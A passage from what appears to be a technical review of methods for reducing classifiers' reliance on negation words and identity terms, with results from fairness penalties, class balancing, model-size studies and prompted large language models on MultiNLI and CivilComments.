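For logit pairing, the training objective is

$$\sum_x \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_x \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, *x′* is a copy of *x* with randomly swapped identity terms, *g* is the log-odds of "toxic", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity probability of 98% and "Some people are straight" one of 2%. Their log-odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8λ to the objective.

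Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They swapped the identity terms in short, harmless comments from another forum and measured the average change in score, which they call the counterfactual token fairness gap. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out others.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
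|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In this example, blindness makes the scores equal by rating both sentences as toxic, while logit pairing rates both as harmless. Augmentation barely helped, perhaps because it gives the model more examples without directly penalizing unequal scores. No method helped much with terms it was not trained on, so the list of terms has to be nearly complete.

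All the methods ranked ordinary test comments about equally well, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. On comments that mention identities, models with smaller gaps recognised more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Product of experts produced the same trade-off on CivilComments.

Equal scores across identities may also leave other problems in place. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues point out in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (2021) that some groups appear more often in comments directed at them, and others in comments that describe something. Swapping only the identity doesn't teach a model to treat "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" differently from a report that people call transgender activists extremists, as it should.

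Balashankar and colleagues add template sentences that vary both the identity and the intent of the comment. Their method penalizes score differences between identities and rewards them between intents. On Civil Comments data, it raised BERT's AUC by about 7% for comments that mention Black people and by 0.5% overall. It handled descriptive comments better than identity swaps alone, but did worse on directed comments about women, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities. The dataset doesn't record intent, so the researchers used another classifier to label it.

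### When an edit changes the right answer

All of these tests and methods depend on knowing the correct label after the edit. Deleting a negation word usually changes the label, so an editor has to rephrase the sentence. In *UNMASK*, a human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the original label was still correct for 45 of 50 inference pairs and 49 of 50 comments. The failures were subtle, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

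An edit can also leave too much of the cue. In one example from the paper, the original hypothesis says that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one" knows how to build it. The edited version says that they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because neither word is on its list, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", the test underestimates how much the model relies on negation.

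Swapping identity terms is harder still, because a sentence may be insulting about only one group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only "gay" is commonly used as an insult, so the two sentences shouldn't get the same score. Jokes also often depend on a stereotype about one group. "Lock up your silver, a Roma family has moved in" is an ethnic slur, but with "Norwegian" in place of "Roma" it is just puzzling. A model trained to give both versions the same score has to either miss the slur or flag the harmless version.

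With λ = 5, logit pairing misclassified 83 toxic comments about identities that the standard model had caught, and one of the researchers judged that a swap would have changed the correct label in 27 of them. Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, whose labels are less likely to depend on which group is mentioned. The model still learned to treat the terms as nearly interchangeable, even in toxic comments, where the average gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

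Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, object more generally that a model shouldn't learn to ignore identity terms, because they can be important evidence. They instead gave BERT a subjectivity score for each comment and information about whether it mentions an identity. This improved its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments found, by up to 2.4% on four datasets. A subjectivity score can help with a factual statement about mosques, but it contains no information about which stereotypes belong to which group.

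Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to filter out the bad swaps automatically. They kept a swapped sentence only if the language model GPT-2 found it at least as probable as the original:

$$P(x') \geq P(x)$$

The filter is based on the idea that GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes. GPT-2 should therefore assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism when "Muslim" is replaced with another group. The filter would then discard that swap, so the classifier could still score the two versions differently.

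On posts from the social network Gab, logit pairing with all swaps of non-hateful posts lowered BERT's F1 score from 73.3 to 70.0. Using the filtered swaps left the score at 73.3 and reduced the gap on template sentences, where the group shouldn't matter, from 1.99 to 0.87. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the F1 score rose from 78.5 to 82.0 and the gap fell from 1.16 to 0.53.

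The filter is less reliable than these results suggest. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues acted as annotators and chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hate speech and likelihood. They agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probability is also only a rough guide to the label. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) notes that stereotypical content isn't always hateful, so a swap can make a sentence less probable without changing whether it is hate speech.

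## Experiments on model size, pretraining and large language models

Nearly all the debiasing experiments used BERT or models of similar size, roughly 110 million parameters. A larger or better-pretrained network might not need the cue, because a word like "never" adds little by itself if the network can interpret the whole hypothesis. But a larger network can also memorise more of its training data, including the exceptions to the cue.

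More pretraining doesn't help equally on both datasets. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa with standard training did better than BERT on the worst MultiNLI group but worse on the worst CivilComments group. With DFR, the two models performed about equally on CivilComments.

### Model size under standard training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of BERT on MultiNLI. Earlier work on images had found that larger networks could do worse on rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight. Pham and colleagues instead used standard training, with 20 passes for each model, and averaged each model's errors over the last ten.

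Worst-group error fell steadily as pretrained models increased in size, but size had almost no effect on it in models that started from random weights.

Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable. With group labels, group DRO is the better choice, since their standard BERT reached 67.5% accuracy in the worst group, ten points below Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model. The experiment doesn't show that larger models rely less on negation words, because a model that is better at inference in general will make fewer errors on pairs with negation even if it uses the cue as much as before. Pham and colleagues did not test their models on CivilComments.

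### Class balancing over long training

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) argue that the effect of model size depends on how training handles rare labels. They fine-tuned five sizes of pretrained BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million parameters, on both datasets. They trained each model for 20 passes without early stopping and repeated every run with three random seeds. For CivilComments, they merged the eight identities into one cue, which gives four groups.

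They compared three ways of balancing toxic and harmless comments: discarding some harmless ones (subsetting), drawing toxic ones more often (upsampling) and giving toxic ones more weight in the loss (upweighting). MultiNLI needed no class balancing.

On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training with both upsampling and upweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. As a remedy, LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which discards some of the non-toxic comments and then upsamples the toxic ones.

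The group sizes show how much each method repeats comments. In the table, each pass is assumed to draw as many comments as the training set contains.

| Method | Comments kept | Times BERT sees each toxic comment | Times BERT sees each remaining harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 269,038 | 20 | 20 |
| Upsampling | 269,038 | 88 | 11 |
| Subsetting | 61,030 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture, three harmless per toxic | 122,060 | 40 | 13 |

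LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smaller group of toxic comments, those that mention no identity. But upsampling by label repeats every toxic comment equally often, whether or not it mentions an identity. A simpler explanation is that BERT memorises the toxic comments in both groups, after which their extra weight stops mattering and the model moves back towards the result of standard training.

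Mixture balancing reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, the highest of the four methods. This figure is for four groups, so it can't be compared with results for the usual 16. The best mixture had three harmless comments for each toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues chose the same ratio whether they used worst-group accuracy or either of two rules that need no group labels, one of which was worst-class accuracy.

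Well-tuned early stopping also seems to prevent the collapse. This helps explain why upsampling by label did well in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, where they used group labels to decide when to stop.

### Model size with and without balancing

With suitable class balancing, larger models usually had higher worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues report gains of up to 12 points among models large enough to fit all their training data, and up to 40 points among models too small to do so. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as size increased, with the largest declines on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case, so it could not be used to detect these declines.

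*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the same researchers, reports that moving from BERT Small (28.8 million parameters) to BERT Base (109 million) raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by up to 12 points. Increasing model size on unbalanced data, however, could lower it by more than 10 points.

Even with balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit the training set. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy kept rising with model size, and no size of BERT reached 100% training accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that scaling helps because realistic language datasets are too complex for standard models to fit completely. The MultiNLI results are weak support for this explanation, since Sagawa and colleagues' BERT fit nearly all the training pairs and still did badly on new pairs from the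 worst group. LaBonte and colleagues' smallest BERT also has 4% of the parameters of their largest, so much of the improvement probably comes from larger models being better at inference in general.

Zhang also tested balancing with group labels. Upweighting by group also collapsed on both CivilComments and MultiNLI, and upsampling by group collapsed on CivilComments. Knowing the right groups therefore doesn't prevent the failure. Group balancing puts a very large weight on the rarest examples, which encourages memorisation.

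The evidence on subsetting is inconsistent. Zhang describes it as stable on CivilComments, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of only 51.2% with it. The group sizes don't explain such a poor result. Subsetting by label would leave the groups close to balanced, with about 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity and 19,000 that don't, and about 17,800 toxic comments that mention an identity and 12,700 that don't.

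### Differences that remain after balancing

Equal numbers don't make the groups equally easy to learn. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features vary in the direction where they vary most, λ, and compared the smaller and larger group within each label:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\text{smaller group}}}{\lambda_{\text{larger group}}}$$

For BERT Small, this ratio was at least 1 for every label in both text datasets, so examples from the smaller group were more spread out. This may make them harder for a single last layer to separate from examples with other labels.

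In all three CivilComments runs, the harmless label had both the higher ratio and the larger accuracy gap between comments with and without an identity mention. So after class balancing, the identity cue may matter most for harmless comments, where it leads to false flags. On MultiNLI, the label with the highest ratio had the largest accuracy gap in only one of three runs, as expected by chance with three labels. The spread of the features therefore at best partly explains the accuracy gaps.

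In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the same group of researchers, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, asked why refitting only the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are not group-balanced. They found that refitting helped when the held-out data had a more even mix of groups than the training data, but gave no improvement when the mix was the same. Methods that balance only the labels also make the groups more even as a side effect. This supports the suspicion that much of DFR's gain on CivilComments comes from balancing. The researchers had first suspected that refitting helps because training squeezes the features of each label towards a single point, while held-out examples keep their variety, but their measurements didn't support this.

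### Why prompting is different

A large language model can do both tasks without fine-tuning, given a prompt that contains an instruction and the text. Fine-tuning teaches BERT which labels go with negation words or identity terms in the two datasets. Prompting can't teach a large language model these associations in the same way because it doesn't change the model's weights.

A prompted model may still have learned similar associations during pretraining. Its training text includes online discussions, and more than half of the comments containing the word "gay" in the Wikipedia data that Dixon and colleagues studied were toxic. Further training on human judgments can add the raters' biases.

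The model may also have seen the test data. Sagawa and colleagues built their MultiNLI test set from the official training and development sets, whose labels are public. The CivilComments comments and labels are also public. If a model has memorised the answers, its accuracy will hide any reliance on the cue. If it has trained on other examples from the same dataset, it may have learned the cue from them. An accuracy score alone can't distinguish these cases from genuine ability.

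### Negation added to MultiNLI pairs

The closest test of prompted models on the negation cue uses modified MultiNLI pairs. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, took 3,000 pairs with equally common labels and added a clause such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. Adding something that is always true leaves the correct label unchanged:

$$h \land \text{true} \equiv h$$

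They tried four kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds three solved examples. Chain-of-thought prompts include an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then accuracy on the pairs with the added clause.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Few-shot, step by step |
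|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% → 54.3% | 83.9% → 49.7% | 81.3% → 58.3% | 83.0% → 67.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% → 53.1% | 77.9% → 45.6% | 72.7% → 65.2% | 72.4% → 63.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% → 39.8% | 61.7% → 50.0% | 64.7% → 51.5% | 71.7% → 53.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% → 52.4% | 57.8% → 45.2% | 60.3% → 56.6% | 70.9% → 58.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% → 54.6% | 59.1% → 50.3% | 56.3% → 49.2% | 60.6% → 47.5% |
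| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1% → 37.7% | 40.2% → 37.0% | 48.0% → 43.8% | 43.8% → 39.3% |

GPT-4 lost 31 points with the zero-shot prompt and answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it associates negation with that label. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss to 23 points, and adding solved examples reduced it to 16.

Negation accounts for only part of the loss. Yuan and colleagues also added phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times in a row at various positions. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell to 67.4%, so strange, irrelevant text alone can cause many errors. Also, one of the six negated clauses, "and history never change", isn't clearly true, and a careful reader might call a hypothesis that contains it false. If every such pair not already labelled a contradiction became one, this would account for at most 11 points of the drop.

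The clauses did much less damage in sentiment classification. When Yuan and colleagues added them to film-review sentences, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.2%. The clauses may be more disruptive in natural language inference because the model has to check an extra claim, about green and red, against a premise that doesn't mention colours.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The few-shot results for negation fit this claim, since accuracy fell by 3, 9 and 13 points for the three sizes of LLaMA2, from smallest to largest. But the smallest model's accuracy was already close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

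These models are now several generations old. No one seems to have published accuracies for current large language models on the six standard MultiNLI groups, so there is no direct measurement of how much of the negation gap remains.

### How language models process "not"

A language model can also make the opposite mistake and answer as if a negation weren't there. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in six open-weight models, using its own prompts instead of MultiNLI pairs. For example, some models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

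They wrote 162 questions in four versions each, and paired every negated prompt with a positive one. Each pair has two candidate answers, one correct for each prompt. Let *m* be the model's raw score for the answer that fits the negated prompt, minus its score for the other answer. The model is right on a negated prompt if

$$m_{\text{negated}} > 0$$

and it is sensitive to the negation if

$$m_{\text{negated}} > m_{\text{positive}}$$

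For example, *m* might be −5 for the positive prompt and −2 for the negated one. The negation has moved the scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
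| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Accuracy on negated prompts is close to the 50% that guessing between two candidates would give. Yet the scores almost always move in the right direction, so the models do process the negation.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in the later layers. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one word position to another. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each position draw only on itself and the first position in the text, which carries no useful information. This raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they used the starting layer that worked best on those same prompts. Even so, about a third of the answers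 were wrong.

The late attention seems to promote words that often occur with the topic, such as "bird" with "fly", whether or not a negation comes before it. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this shortcut early in the pretraining of OLMo 2. Its accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation early on.

They then looked for the mechanism that handles negation correctly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

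1. In the early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. In Llama, a simple classifier could detect the negation there almost perfectly by layer 4.
2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation raises the score of "solid".
3. The same layers also lower the scores of words related to the original phrase, but less often.
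4. Later parts of the network turn the representation into an answer.

To compare the second and third steps, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to examine the ten words whose scores each layer raised or lowered most. It found a word related to the negated meaning among the raised words for over 80% of prompts, and a word related to the original phrase among the lowered words for over 30%. They conclude that building a new meaning matters more than suppressing the old one. The comparison may be biased toward that conclusion, since far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "in Asia".

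A BERT classifier that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction gives negation too much weight, whereas these models give it too little. In both cases, the network may represent the meaning better than its answers reflect. DFR relies on this possibility when it refits BERT's last layer.

### Identity terms and prompted toxicity judgments

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity detection by eleven language models on 30,000 comments from Civil Comments that human raters had not labelled toxic. All eleven wrongly flagged a larger share of comments with offensive terms than of those without. Larger models tended to flag fewer comments than smaller ones from the same family. But about half of GPT-4o's false flags were on comments without offensive terms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

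To look for other causes, Wang and colleagues had three of the models imagine who might have written a short comment and in what situation. They then measured whether each topic was closer in meaning to the imagined scene than to the comment itself. If *g* is the difference in closeness, the topic's score is

$$I = P(g > 0) - P(g < 0)$$

Wang and colleagues compared this score between comments that a model had wrongly flagged and comments that it had correctly passed. The difference was large for political topics, near zero for Black people and negative for White people. The scenes aren't reliable explanations of the models' judgments, as they acknowledge, and most of the short comments don't need to mention any group. A near-zero difference therefore doesn't show that the word "Black" has no effect on a model's decision.

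In a second, more direct test of topics, Wang and colleagues put an introduction such as "In a discussion about politics, someone commented" before 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral introduction, one about politics raised the share of comments falsely flagged by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and one about Republicans raised it by 0.2 to 1.2. They did not try introductions that mention race, religion or sexuality, and they do not report error rates by the identity a comment mentions.

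*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) comes closer to testing the identity cue. It reuses the answers of 56 language models to 2,000 CivilComments prompts, half of which mention Black people and half White people. It measures fairness as the difference in how often a model flags each half. This is a poor test of the cue, because a model that flagged far too many comments about race in general could have almost no gap. Koh and colleagues' group DRO models, for example, wrongly flagged harmless comments about Black people and White people almost equally often, but those about Christians far less often.

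*Rating the Raters* uses other hate speech data to estimate each language model's general strictness and a separate adjustment for each of 14 identity subgroups. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest adjustments overall, so newer models don't necessarily apply the same standard to every group. But these comments target a group, so the results don't show how often a model flags harmless mentions of it.

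There seem to be no direct measurements of current models' accuracy on all 16 CivilComments groups, or of how their answers change when only the identity term changes.

### Fine-tuning a language model on a cue

Fine-tuning a large language model on biased labels can bring back its reliance on spurious cues. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The model learned this cue and did badly on test reviews where the correlation was reversed.

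To fix this, they named the cue in the training prompt, instructing the model to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance, and left the instruction out at test time. The best version restored most of the lost accuracy. This may work because the instruction already accounts for the high ratings, so training builds less of the association into the model itself. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

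The experiment used neither MultiNLI nor CivilComments, and its planted correlation was perfect, unlike the correlations in those datasets. The method doesn't need a group label for each example, but someone still has to know the cue and describe it accurately.
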